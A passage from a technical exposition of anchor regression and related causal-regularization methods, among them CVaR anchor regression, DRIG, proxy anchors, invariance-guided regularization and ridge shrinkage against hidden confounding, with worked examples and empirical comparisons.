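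The error of $b^\gamma$ is below 5, the error of the causal coefficient, whenever $t^2 < 2\gamma + 2$. For $\gamma = 5$, the predictor is optimal for shifts of up to 2.24 by the theorem, but it has a lower error than the causal coefficient until the shift reaches 3.46, which leaves some room for underestimating the shift. The causal coefficient is never the best choice for a known finite bound, because the lowest achievable worst-case error for shifts of up to $\sqrt\gamma$ is $5 - 4/(\gamma + 2)$, which is always below 5.

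Rothenhäusler and colleagues found a similar but less tidy pattern in real data. They predicted 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, with the day as the anchor. They trained on four of five consecutive blocks of time and tested on the remaining one. Larger values of γ reduced the error on the days that were hardest to predict and slightly increased it on the easiest days. The best γ for the 90th percentile of daily error was about 2, which lowered that error by 10 percent relative to pooling. The best γ for the 5th percentile was about 0.35. They found these values using the test blocks, so the 10 percent reduction relies on hindsight.

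Sometimes there is no tradeoff. If $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma \to \infty$ give the same coefficients, those coefficients minimize both terms of the objective, so every value of $\gamma$ gives the same predictor. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this agreement anchor stability. If the predictor also leaves no shared error in any hospital, its error stays the same under shifts of any size in the directions seen in training. Under further conditions, including that some anchor acts on each input, anchor stability implies that there is no hidden confounder and that the coefficients are causal effects. An analyst can check for anchor stability before choosing $\gamma$.

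### Anchors that are not valid instruments

A hospital identifier used as an anchor is rarely a valid instrument. Some hospitals admit sicker patients, so the anchor affects the hidden confounder, and some record outcomes differently, so it affects the target. Anchor regression allows both effects and requires only that nothing else in the model influences the anchor. The proof above holds whichever variables $M$ moves, so the protected set includes shifts in the confounder or the target, provided that the anchor moved them in training.

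The drawback is that the data no longer identify the causal effect. As γ grows, the coefficients still approach those that make the hospitals' average residuals smallest, but these can be far from the causal ones. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, are not very concerned about this. They think people can use procedures with a causal interpretation simply to make predictions more robust.

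Failing to recover the causal coefficient may not hurt prediction. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the deployment shift acts on the hidden confounder. They compare anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ to the adjusted predictor, the pooled predictor and a predictor that uses the true causal coefficient. The causal predictor had the largest error at every shift size. The adjusted and pooled predictors were slightly better than anchor regression for small shifts. For medium and large shifts, anchor regression had the smallest error, which grew only slowly with shift size.

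A small change to the running example reproduces this. Let the anchor move $H$ instead of $X$:

$$H := A + \varepsilon_H, \qquad X := H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y := X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

From one hospital to the other, the average of $X$ now rises by 2 and the average of $Y$ by 6. Using the hospital as an instrument would therefore give an effect of 3 for $X$, although the true effect is still 1. The anchor regression coefficient is $(3\gamma + 4)/(\gamma + 2)$, which rises from 2 toward 3 as $\gamma$ increases, moving away from the causal value. If a shift $t$ in $H$ replaces the anchor at deployment, the errors for each $\gamma$ are the same as in the table above. The causal coefficient has an error of $5 + 4t^2$, as found earlier for shifts in $H$. At $|t| = 2.24$ this error is 25, compared with 4.43 for $\gamma = 5$.

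The stable predictor in this case relies more on the confounded relationship. When $H$ rises by one unit, $X$ rises by one and $Y$ by three, so a predictor that multiplies $X$ by 3 matches the shift in $Y$ exactly.

### Where the protection ends

Raising γ for extra protection can make the predictor worse when the shift is in a direction that the anchor never moved during training. If the anchor moved $X$, as in the original running example, but $H$ shifts at deployment, the factor in front of $t^2$ is $(3 - b^\gamma)^2$. It rises steadily from 1 at $\gamma = 0$ to 1.78 at $\gamma = 1$ and 2.94 at $\gamma = 5$, and it approaches 4 as $\gamma$ goes to infinity.

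Data from $k$ hospitals can reveal at most $k - 1$ independent directions of shift, because only the differences between hospital averages are informative. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe a case with a single anchor that raises one input by 1 and the hidden confounder by 2. Every protected shift then moves the confounder exactly twice as far as the input, so a shift in the input alone is not protected against, however large γ is. Adding a second anchor that moves only the input extends protection to any combination of the two shifts, if γ is large enough. But in their example, no choice of coefficients then keeps the error constant, so a large enough shift always increases it. They also caution that including anchors whose shifts will not recur makes the predictor needlessly conservative.

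The protected set can fit poorly even in directions where the training data contain shifts, because its shape depends only on the mean square of those shifts. In an example from Londschien, 90 percent of the training data come from environments that shift the first input by 1, up or down, and 10 percent from environments that shift a second input by 3. The mean square is the same for both inputs, since $0.9 \times 1^2 = 0.1 \times 3^2 = 0.9$, so the protected set is a disc of radius $\sqrt{0.9\gamma}$. Covering the rare shifts requires $\gamma = 10$, which also guards against shifts of 3 in the first input, where only shifts of 1 occurred. Londschien's remedy averages the squared mean residuals over only the worst-affected environments, rather than all of them, and covers the rare shifts with $\gamma = 1$.

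The theorem is also limited to changes that add something to a variable from outside. The addition can be random, so the protected set includes some cases where an input only becomes more variable. It does not include changes to the coefficients in $B$. Yang and colleagues made such a change in their simulation when they reversed the effect of the target on an input, which helps to explain anchor regression's weak result there.

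Finally, the proof requires the residual to be linear in the shift. If $Y$ depends nonlinearly on $X$, the effect of a shift depends on where it starts, and training shifts of size 1 provide little information about the effect of shifts of size 3. Rothenhäusler and colleagues define a nonlinear version with the same two-part objective. They conjecture that it behaves similarly but give no comparable description of the shifts it protects against. Other methods face this difficulty too. Jakobsen gives conditions under which a worst-case-optimal predictor can be learned from training data, and proves that several of them are necessary.

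### Classification and censored outcomes

Squared error does not suit every outcome. Some outcomes are binary, such as whether a patient develops kidney failure. Others are censored, as when a survival study ends while a patient is still alive and researchers know only a lower limit for the survival time. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends anchor regression to such cases by predicting the whole distribution of the outcome. It replaces squared error with the negative log-likelihood, and the residual with a score residual.

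To define the score residual, add a constant $\alpha$ to the prediction for one observation. The score residual $r$ is the derivative of that observation's log-likelihood with respect to $\alpha$, at $\alpha = 0$. In linear regression with normal noise, this is the ordinary residual divided by the noise's standard deviation. In logistic regression it is the outcome, coded 0 or 1, minus the predicted probability. In a survival model it is 1 or 0, depending on whether the event has happened, minus the cumulative risk that the model predicted up to that time. The new objective for $n$ observations is

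$$-\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i + \frac{\xi}{n}\,\lVert \Pi_A r \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood of observation $i$ and $\xi$ sets the strength of the penalty. With logistic regression and hospitals as anchors, the penalty is the squared gap between a hospital's actual event rate and its average predicted probability, averaged over patients. For normal outcomes with constant variance, the method reduces to ordinary anchor regression with $\xi = (\gamma - 1)/2$. Londschien and colleagues apply the same idea to yes-or-no outcomes and to boosted decision trees. They use a probit model, which derives probabilities from the normal distribution, because it makes the objective convex and the logistic model does not.

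The guarantees are weaker than in the linear case. Kook and colleagues prove that, as $\xi$ goes to infinity, the mean score residual stays the same under interventions on the anchor, provided that this mean depends linearly on the anchor in training. They have no equivalent of the worst-case theorem, and the rest of the residual distribution may change. The method also does not recover the causal coefficient, even when the anchor is a valid instrument, and their simulations show bias in the estimated coefficient.

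Those simulations do support the general pattern. In one set, the outcome had ten ordered categories and the anchor was $-1$ or $+1$ in training. A stronger penalty improved predictions when the anchor had a weak effect on the input and was set to 1.8 or 3 at test time. It made predictions worse when the anchor had a strong effect and was set to 1, a value already present in training. Very large shifts cause a separate problem for categorical outcomes, especially those with only two categories, because they push nearly every case into the lowest or highest category.

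Kook and colleagues also predicted house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, using the town as the anchor and leaving out one of 92 towns at a time. A moderate penalty improved predictions for the three hardest areas to predict, Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End, but worsened them for most other towns. The dataset records every price above \$50,000 as \$50,000, and the improvement shrank slightly when the model treated those prices as censored. All the coefficients moved toward zero as the penalty grew, which Kook and colleagues take as a sign that town may be a weak instrument, one that affects the inputs too little to help much in estimating their effects.

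## Other ways to bound the shift

In anchor regression, the mean square of the training shifts determines the shape of the protected set. Later methods also assume a bounded shift, but they use other features of the training data, such as the largest shifts, differences in variance, or changes in the regression coefficients.

### Rare but large shifts

CVaR anchor regression, the method that Londschien proposed for rare shifts, changes only the penalty term:

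$$E\big[(R - P_A R)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big((P_A R)^2\big).$$

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is a finance term for the average of the worst outcomes. If the anchor identifies hospitals, the penalty averages the squared mean residual over only the worst-affected hospitals, which together hold a fraction $\alpha$ of the patients. With $\alpha = 1$, the method is ordinary anchor regression.

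The average over the worst cases is also the largest average that anyone could produce by reweighting the hospitals, as long as no hospital counts for more than $1/\alpha$ times its actual share. Each choice of weights gives the training shifts a different mean square, and therefore a different ellipsoid of protected shifts. The method protects against every shift that lies in at least one of these ellipsoids. If $\delta_e$ is the shift in environment $e$, $w_e$ its share of the data and $q_e$ its new weight, the protected set is

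$$\bigcup_{q}\Big\{v : vv^\top \preceq \gamma \sum_e q_e\,\delta_e\delta_e^\top\Big\}, \qquad 0 \le q_e \le w_e/\alpha, \quad \sum_e q_e = 1.$$

In the last section's example, common environments shift the first input by 1, and rare environments, which make up a tenth of the data, shift the second by 3. Ordinary anchor regression needed $\gamma = 10$, which makes the protected set a disc of radius 3. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, putting a weight $q$ on the rare environments gives an ellipse that extends $\sqrt{1-q}$ along the first axis and $3\sqrt q$ along the second. As $q$ varies, these ellipses fill a diamond with corners at $\pm 1$ on the first axis and $\pm 3$ on the second. The diamond contains every training shift and has an area of 6, compared with 28 for the disc.

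The smaller set costs less accuracy. In Londschien's version of the example, each input is a noisy measurement of a hidden confounder, and the target is the sum of the two confounders plus noise. Solving for the coefficients gives these expected squared errors:

| Predictor | Common environments | Rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma = 10$ | 3.68 | 2.74 |
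| CVaR anchor regression, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 3.45 | 2.45 |

The CVaR version beats ordinary anchor regression in both kinds of environment, although pooling remains the most accurate in the common ones.

The advantage depends on the shape of the shifts. If they follow a normal distribution, the average over the worst environments is a fixed multiple of the ordinary average. Lowering α then has the same effect as raising γ, except that the estimate is noisier. Small environments are also a problem because they can have large average residuals by chance and be counted among the worst.

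Londschien tested the method on New York taxi fares, with the pickup zone as the anchor. The training data were about 6 million trips from July 2019 in 261 zones, and the test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the pandemic. Lowering α and γ together reduced the average error in the worst tenth of zones while leaving the overall average about the same. This held for a linear model, boosted trees and a neural network, although the theorem covers only the linear model. However, Londschien matched the settings on their average error in April 2020, so the study shows that a better tradeoff existed but not that an analyst could have found it in July 2019.

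Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) is a simpler way to focus on the worst environments. It minimizes the largest total error in any training environment. But total error includes noise that no predictor can remove, so a hospital with erratic records can determine the result. In another of Londschien's examples, a method that averaged total error over the worst environments did worse than ordinary anchor regression because of this noise. CVaR anchor regression avoids the problem by reweighting only the average residuals.

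### Differences in variance

A difference in noise between environments can also be informative. Suppose two equally large hospitals have the same average $X$, but $X$ varies more in the second. In the running example, let the anchor add nothing to $X$ in the first hospital and a random amount with mean 0 and variance 2 in the second. The average residual is then zero in both hospitals for every coefficient $b$. Anchor regression therefore has nothing to penalize and returns the pooled coefficient, 5/3, for every γ.

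DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), which Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, proposed, can use the difference because it compares errors instead of average residuals. Let $R_e(b)$ be the expected squared error in environment $e$, and let environment 0 be a reference in which the variables vary least. DRIG minimizes

$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e\,\big[R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big],$$

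where the weights $\omega_e$ add up to 1. With $\gamma = 0$ this is least squares in the reference environment, and with $\gamma = 1$ it is the pooled predictor. In the two-hospital example, $R_1 - R_0 = 2(1-b)^2$, so with equal weights DRIG minimizes $R_0 + \gamma(1-b)^2$. The solution is $b = (\gamma+4)/(\gamma+2)$, the same formula that anchor regression gave when the hospitals' averages differed.

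To describe the protected set, let $v$ now stand for everything that enters the structural equations from outside at deployment, both noise and shift. Let $S_e$ be the matrix of second moments of the corresponding terms in training environment $e$. DRIG minimizes the worst-case error over

$$E[vv^\top] \preceq S_0 + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e (S_e - S_0).$$

DRIG covers changes in variance as well as in averages. If the environments differ only in their averages and the reference has no shift, DRIG and anchor regression are identical. In general, the set of shifts DRIG protects against contains anchor regression's set and often extends in more directions. For example, the averages of two hospitals differ along a single direction, but if every variable is noisier in the second hospital, DRIG protects against shifts in all directions. The larger set is an advantage only if such shifts occur, because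 at the same γ DRIG loses more accuracy than anchor regression when they do not.

Shen and colleagues' main theorem requires that the second moments of the noise be no larger in the reference environment than in any other environment, in every direction, although they also give a weaker condition. They compared the methods in two simulations with one input and $\gamma = 5$. When only the input shifted, DRIG had a lower error than the causal predictor under small and moderate shifts, and than pooling under strong ones. It also generally did better than anchor regression. When the target's own equation shifted too, the causal predictor's error was no longer constant, and DRIG clearly did better than every other method. But the test shifts in that simulation moved the input and the target in exactly the same proportions as the training shifts, which is the most favourable case for DRIG.

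DRIG and CVaR anchor regression therefore treat noise in opposite ways. DRIG is the better choice if a noisier training hospital is a sign that future hospitals may be noisier still. If the noise is peculiar to that hospital, protecting against more of it reduces accuracy for no benefit.

Yang and colleagues combined DRIG with their synthetic-environment penalty and found that the combination had the lowest worst-case error in most settings on gene-expression data from human cells.

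### Stability of error between two environments

Kania and Wit (2022), in *Causal Regularization*, had earlier proposed a similar objective for two environments, one without the shift (error $R_0$) and one with it (error $R_1$). They minimize

$$\tfrac12\,(R_1 + R_0) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(R_1 - R_0).$$

The first part is the average error over the two environments, and the second penalizes the difference between their errors. Rearranging gives DRIG's objective with equal weights and $\gamma = 1 + \lambda$. The protected set contains shifts whose mean square in every direction is at most $(1+\lambda)/2$ times that in the shifted environment.

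Kania and Wit make a stronger assumption than Shen and colleagues, namely that the shift acts directly only on the inputs and never on the target. In return, the penalty has a causal meaning. If $\beta$ contains the causal coefficients and $G$ is the difference between the two environments' second-moment matrices of the inputs, then

$$R_1 - R_0 = (b - \beta)^\top G\,(b-\beta).$$

The difference in error is therefore zero at the causal coefficients. It is positive everywhere else if the shift moved the inputs in every direction. As λ grows, the solution approaches the causal Dantzig estimator, an existing method that chooses coefficients so that each input has the same covariance with the residual in both environments.

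Stopping short of that limit also helps when data are limited. The causal Dantzig estimator inverts an estimate of $G$, which is close to zero when the environments barely differ, so small sampling errors can change the coefficients a lot. In simulations with moderate sample sizes, Kania and Wit found much lower errors at intermediate values of λ, even when the variance of the test shifts was 10 to 1,000 times that of the training shifts. Someone who expects enormous shifts may therefore still do better with partial protection if they have too little data to estimate the causal coefficients well.

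Kania and Wit also applied the method to New York's Fulton fish market, predicting the quantity sold from the price. They trained on Mondays, Tuesdays and Thursdays, with stormy and fair days as the two environments, and tested on Wednesdays. Their method, with λ chosen by cross-validation, had a lower error than the causal Dantzig estimator in all 1,000 resamples of the test data. The resamples all came from the same Wednesdays, so they are not independent tests. The comparison also leaves out the pooled predictor, so it is evidence that partial protection works better than full protection, but not that either works better than none.

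### Anchors measured with error

Sometimes the variable that drives the differences between environments is not recorded. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, by Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), gives the examples of smoking habits and socioeconomic status, which affect both current health and later outcomes. An analyst may have only a proxy, an observed variable that carries noisy information about the unrecorded one.

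Suppose that the anchor $A$ has variance 1 and the proxy is $W = \beta_W A + \varepsilon_W$, with noise independent of everything else. The simplest approach is to run anchor regression with $W$ in place of $A$. But a regression of the residual on $W$ recovers only part of what $A$ would explain, a fraction equal to the proxy's reliability:

$$\rho = \frac{\beta_W^2}{\beta_W^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_W)}.$$

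The penalty shrinks by this factor, so the effective protection strength is $1 + \rho(\gamma - 1)$ instead of $\gamma$. If half of the proxy's variance is noise, setting $\gamma = 5$ gives an effective strength of only 3. In the running example, this protects against shifts of up to 1.73 instead of 2.24, and the coefficient is 1.40 instead of 1.29.

With a single anchor of known reliability, the analyst could compensate by raising γ, in this case to 9. But the analyst generally cannot determine the reliability from data on $X$, $Y$ and $W$. With several anchors, even knowing the reliability may not be enough. If the proxies measure income accurately but smoking poorly, a γ large enough to cover shifts in smoking gives more protection than needed against shifts in income. Full invariance avoids this problem because, with unlimited data and a proxy that responds to every direction in which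 the anchor varies, the penalty is zero for exactly the same predictors whether the analyst uses the anchor or the proxy. Measurement noise therefore matters mainly to analysts who want protection against shifts up to a particular size.

A second proxy $Z$ solves the problem if its noise is independent of the noise in $W$. Oberst and colleagues replace the penalty with a product that uses both proxies. With one anchor it is

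$$\frac{E[RW]\;E[RZ]}{E[WZ]}.$$

The two noise terms are independent, so they average out of $E[WZ]$, and the expression equals the penalty computed from $A$ itself. This restores the full anchor regression guarantee. With several anchors, a matrix version works if each proxy responds to every direction in which the anchors vary. But independence is a strong assumption. If patients understate their smoking on two questionnaires by similar amounts, the errors are positively correlated, so $E[WZ]$ is too large and the penalty is again too weak.

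Oberst and colleagues also show how to use advance knowledge of the shift. Suppose that a deployer of the running example expects the value $t$ that replaces $A$ to have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$. For a predictor $bX + a$, the expected error is

$$(3-b)^2 + (1+s^2)(1-b)^2 + 1 + \big((1-b)\mu - a\big)^2.$$

The intercept $a = (1-b)\mu$ removes the last term. The best slope is then $(s^2+4)/(s^2+2)$, which is the anchor regression formula with $s^2$ in place of γ. This slope depends only on how uncertain the shift is, not on its expected size. If the deployer knows the shift exactly, $s^2$ is zero and the result is the corrected predictor from the first section, $2X - t$. So a large, predictable shift calls for less protection than a small, unpredictable one. When the anchor is unobserved, two proxies are enough for this method too.

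### When the coefficients themselves change

All the methods above assume that the coefficients linking the variables stay the same. Without this assumption, an analyst has to find out which relationships are stable, and invariant causal prediction does so by testing every subset of the inputs. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method can avoid this kind of computational difficulty in general.

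Gu and colleagues consider two environments in which the analyst knows all covariances exactly. They show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of inputs has the same least-squares coefficients, not all zero, in both environments. An algorithm that always solved this problem in time that grows only as a power of the number of inputs could also be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, although nobody has proved it.

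The proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a regression problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and the question is whether all the clauses can hold at once. Three statements can be true or false in eight ways, seven of which satisfy the clause. For every clause, Gu and colleagues create an input for each of these seven ways. They add one extra input for the whole puzzle, so a puzzle with 10 clauses becomes a regression with 71 inputs. They choose the covariances so that an invariant set must contain exactly one input per clause, and the chosen inputs can't contradict each other. Finding an invariant set is then the same as solving the puzzle.

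The problem remains hard even when there is at most one invariant set, when most inputs are uncorrelated, and when an approximate answer is enough. But these are worst-case results, and an analyst's data may be much easier. Anchor regression and DRIG avoid the search by assuming fixed coefficients, an assumption that Gu and colleagues criticize as untestable.

Their own method, invariance-guided regularization, adds a penalty to the pooled error. With $m$ training environments, it minimizes

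$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_e R_e(b) + \gamma \sum_j w_j\,|b_j|.$$

The weight $w_j$ measures how unstable input $j$ is. To compute it, the analyst takes every set of at most $k$ inputs that includes $j$ and measures how much the best prediction from that set varies between environments. The smallest of these values is $w_j$. The method checks sets because an input may be unstable by itself but stable in combination with another. With 100 inputs and $k = 2$, it checks 5,050 sets, compared with about $10^{30}$ in a full search.

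At $\gamma = 0$, the solution is the pooled predictor. As $\gamma$ increases, the coefficients of unstable inputs shrink toward zero. The solution reaches the invariant predictor at a finite $\gamma$ if every stable input belongs to an invariant set of at most $k$ inputs and the environments differ enough to reveal which inputs are unstable. The method also penalizes any stable input that doesn't belong to such a set.

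For any γ, the solution also minimizes the worst-case value of the error minus the mean square of the target. The worst case is taken over distributions in which the inputs keep their pooled second moments and the covariance of input $j$ with the target differs from its pooled value by at most $\gamma w_j$. This set allows relationships with the target to change, which anchor regression does not, but it excludes changes in the means and variances of the inputs, which anchor regression and DRIG protect against.

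Gu and colleagues tested the method on the daily returns of 100 large American companies. They predicted the returns of two property companies, American Tower and Simon Property Group, from the other companies' returns that day and all returns the day before. They trained on two blocks of 100 days, chose the settings on the next 200 days, and tested on four later blocks. The score was the worst $R^2$ in any test block, where a negative value means always predicting zero would have been better.

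| Method | American Tower | Simon Property |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance-guided regularization | 0.131 | 0.048 |
| PCMCI+ (causal discovery for time series) | 0.051 | −0.057 |
| Causal Dantzig | −0.150 | −0.006 |
| Anchor regression / lasso | −0.199 | −0.018 |
| DRIG | −0.553 | −0.201 |

The new method was the only one with a positive score for both companies. But the comparison put anchor regression at a disadvantage, because Gu and colleagues subtracted each variable's average within each block, which removed the only differences that anchor regression can use. Anchor regression therefore reduced to the lasso, and the two share a row. DRIG could still use differences in variance, but these evidently did not indicate how the later blocks would differ.

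Their second test used climate data. They trained on 1950 and 2000, chose settings on 2010 and tested on 2020. The new method had the lowest error for all four quantities, including air temperature and surface pressure, but its errors were only about 3 percent below those of anchor regression, which beat the lasso by less than 1 percent. DRIG did slightly worse than the lasso on all four. The causal Dantzig estimator, which aims at full invariance rather than partial protection, had errors 12 to 23 percent above the lasso's.

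### What each method requires

The methods differ in what an analyst must have or assume before training, and this often narrows the choice.

| Method | Data required | Shifts covered | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression | An observed anchor | Additive, in proportion to the mean square of training shifts | γ |
| CVaR anchor regression | An observed anchor and enough data in each environment | Additive, with extra room for rare large shifts | γ, α |
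| DRIG | Labelled environments, including one with the least variation | Changes in averages and variances, with fixed coefficients | γ, environment weights |
| Kania and Wit's method | Two environments, one of them unshifted | Changes that act directly only on the inputs | λ |
| Anchor regression with one proxy | One noisy measurement of the anchor | As for anchor regression, but smaller by an unknown amount | γ |
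| Anchor regression with two proxies | Two measurements with independent errors | As for anchor regression | γ |
| Targeted anchor regression | The anchor or two proxies | Additive, around an expected shift | Mean and covariance of the anchor at deployment |
| Invariance-guided regularization | Labelled environments | Changes in the inputs' covariances with the target | γ, $k$ |

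## Ridge and related penalties against hidden confounding

Most of the methods so far need environment labels, an anchor or a proxy for one. An analyst with a single unlabelled dataset has none of these, but can still shrink the coefficients. Ridge regression does this by minimizing

$$E[(Y - X^\top b)^2] + \lambda \lVert b \rVert^2.$$

Its usual purpose is to prevent overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in a small sample. Analysts normally choose λ by cross-validation, which means checking predictions on held-out data. With unlimited data there are no chance patterns left to fit, and the best λ for prediction is zero. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, argued that a positive λ can be useful even then, because it can move the coefficients closer to the causal ones. (Kania and Wit later used the same title for a different method.)

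### A calculation with one input

In the running example, $X$ has variance 3 and its covariance with $Y$ is 5, so the ridge coefficient is

$$b = \frac{5}{3+\lambda}.$$

The ridge coefficient equals the pooled coefficient, 5/3, at $\lambda = 0$ and the causal coefficient, 1, at $\lambda = 2$. At $\lambda = 8/9$ it is 9/7, the same as anchor regression gives with $\gamma = 5$. Ridge can therefore reach every compromise between pooling and full invariance without using the anchor. But the data on $X$ and $Y$ do not show how large $\lambda$ should be. If $\lambda$ is above 2, the coefficient falls below 1 and the error is higher than the causal predictor's under every shift. At $\lambda = 7$, for example, the coefficient is 1/2 and the error is $7.5 + t^2/4$, compared with 5 for the causal predictor.

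If the confounder's direct effect on the target has the opposite sign, so that $Y := X - 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, the causal coefficient is still 1, but the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ drops to 1 and the ridge coefficient becomes $1/(3+\lambda)$. Least squares gives 1/3, which is too small, and any positive penalty moves the coefficient further from 1. With $\lambda = 2$ the coefficient is 1/5, and the factor in front of $t^2$ in the error rises from 0.44 to 0.64. Recovering the causal value would require a negative penalty, $\lambda = -2$.

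With one input, shrinkage helps if the confounder inflates the coefficient and hurts if the confounder deflates it. An analyst who doesn't know the sign of the confounding has no reason to expect an improvement.

### Why many inputs change the argument

Let $a$ be the vector of causal coefficients and $h$ the bias from hidden confounding, so that least squares with unlimited data gives $\tilde a = a + h$. With one input, $h$ can only point the same way as $a$ or the opposite way. With many inputs, two vectors whose directions are unrelated are almost always close to perpendicular. Their squared lengths then add up:

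$$\lVert \tilde a \rVert^2 \approx \lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert h \rVert^2.$$

The regression vector is therefore too long. Shrinking it helps overall, even though the confounder has inflated some coefficients and deflated others.

The gain is easy to calculate when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, because ridge then multiplies every coefficient by the same factor $s$. The squared distance from the causal coefficients is $(1-s)^2\lVert a \rVert^2 + s^2\lVert h \rVert^2$. It is smallest at $s = 1-\zeta$, where

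$$\zeta = \frac{\lVert h \rVert^2}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert h \rVert^2}$$

is the confounding strength, a number between 0 and 1. If the bias is as long as the causal vector, $\zeta$ is 1/2, and halving every coefficient cuts the squared distance in half.

In Janzing's model of this kind of bias, independent hidden sources affect every input and the target with random weights. Least squares wrongly attributes chance alignments between the two sets of weights to effects of the inputs, just as it does with chance alignments between the inputs and the noise in a small sample without confounding. Janzing proves that the two problems are mathematically the same if the number of hidden sources in the first equals the number of samples in the second and the weights follow the same distribution as the data. An analyst with unlimited data and 50 hidden sources then faces the same errors in the coefficients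 as one with 50 samples and no confounding.

The parallel also provides a formula for the penalty. Suppose the causal coefficients have independent normal priors with variance $\tau^2$, and the part of the confounding that the inputs can explain has a normal prior with variance $\sigma^2$. Ridge with $\lambda = \sigma^2/\tau^2$ then gives the most probable causal coefficients.

However, cross-validation cannot find this λ. The held-out data contain the same confounding as the training data, so the confounded coefficients predict them well. An analyst has to estimate the strength of confounding in some other way.

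### Estimating the strength of confounding

Janzing uses an estimator from Janzing and Schölkopf (2018), in *Detecting non-causal artifacts in multivariate linear regression models*. It relies on the direction of the regression vector. Suppose that the causal coefficients have variance $\sigma_a^2$ and the confounder's weights on the target have variance $\sigma_c^2$. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance $v$, the expected squared component of $\tilde a$ is

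$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{v}.$$

The regression vector has components of similar size in all directions unless there is confounding, which makes them larger in directions where the inputs vary little. For example, if $\sigma_a^2 = \sigma_c^2 = 1$, the expected squared component is 2 in directions where the inputs have variance 1 and 11 where they have variance 0.1. The estimator finds the ratio $\sigma_c^2/\sigma_a^2$ that best explains the regression vector's observed direction and converts it into an estimate of $\zeta$. Janzing's procedure then increases λ until the squared length of the ridge vector falls to $(1-\zeta)\lVert\tilde a\rVert^2$, the estimated squared length of the causal vector.

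This rule shrinks the coefficients cautiously. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, it would multiply them by $\sqrt{1-\zeta}$, while the best factor is $1-\zeta$. But the estimator could not be used in that case anyway, because the direction of $\tilde a$ contains no information about $\zeta$. For the same reason, the result depends on whether the analyst first rescales the inputs to equal variance. Janzing warns that rescaling uncorrelated inputs ruins the method, and has no general rule for when to rescale.

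With small samples, overfitting also enlarges the regression vector in low-variance directions, so the estimator counts it as confounding. *A Consistent Estimator for Confounding Strength* (Rendsburg, Vankadara and colleagues, 2022) proves that the estimate generally does not converge to the true value when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of samples, and derives a correction for cases with more samples than inputs. Someone who only wants to set a ridge penalty may not need to separate overfitting from confounding, since shrinkage counteracts both.

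Janzing tested the procedure on simulated data with 30 inputs and 30 hidden sources. A run counted as a success if the procedure's coefficients were clearly closer to the causal ones than both the least-squares coefficients and a vector of zeros. It counted as a failure if they were clearly further away than either.

| Simulation | Penalty chosen by | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding, 50 samples | Estimated confounding | 63% | 11% |
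| No confounding, 50 samples | Cross-validation | 65% | 21% |
| Confounding, 1,000 samples | Estimated confounding | 69% | 8% |
| Confounding, 1,000 samples | Cross-validation | 8% | 56% |

The second pair of rows supports the claim that cross-validation shrinks too little for causal purposes. But these conditions favour the method, because Janzing generated the confounding with the random weights that the estimator assumes.

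The results on real data are weaker. In one test, a photodiode measured the light from a screen that showed a nine-pixel webcam image, and a pair of LEDs with a random voltage acted as the confounder. The procedure clearly improved the coefficients in three of twelve cases and made none worse. In the other test, the task was to predict the taste of red wine from its ingredients, with alcohol left out to create confounding. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the error fell from about 0.8 with cross-validation to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with the lasso. But assuming that no ingredient has any effect gives an error of 0.5, so the ridge coefficients were only slightly better than that.

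Janzing does not present strong shrinkage as a solution to hidden confounding and asks readers not to quote the result without its assumptions. Both assumptions fail in the one-input example, because there is only one input and the confounder has a definite direction.

### When a few confounders affect many inputs

Confounding can also come from a few hidden variables that each affect many inputs, a common concern in genetics. *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models* (Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2018) calls this dense confounding and proposes a different kind of shrinkage for it.

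To see how it works, take a single hospital from the running example and give it $p$ inputs, of which only the first affects the target:

$$X_j := H + \varepsilon_j, \qquad Y := X_1 + 2H + \varepsilon_Y.$$

The confounder adds $2/(p+1)$ to every least-squares coefficient. With one input the bias is 1, which gives the coefficient of 2 found earlier for a single hospital. With 100 inputs the bias is about 0.02 per coefficient. Bühlmann and Ćevid call this a blessing of dimensionality, since the length of the whole bias vector also shrinks, roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt p$.

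The small biases still matter for prediction because all the inputs rise together when $H$ rises. With 100 inputs, the pooled predictor recovers $H$ almost perfectly and has an error of 1.04, compared with 5 for the causal predictor. If a shift adds $t$ to every input without changing $H$, the pooled error grows to about $1.04 + 3.92t^2$, which exceeds 5 once $t$ is slightly above 1.

The same pattern makes the confounding visible. The inputs have variance 101 along the direction that weights them all equally and variance 1 along every perpendicular direction. The bias vector points exactly along the high-variance direction. The causal vector has only one hundredth of its squared length there because it involves a single input. Shrinking the data along that direction therefore removes most of the confounding and little of the causal signal.

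Ćevid and colleagues do this with the Trim transform. They write the data matrix as $X = UDV^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the singular values $d_i$, which measure the spread of the data along each direction. They then cap these values at their median $\tau$ and apply the same transformation to the target:

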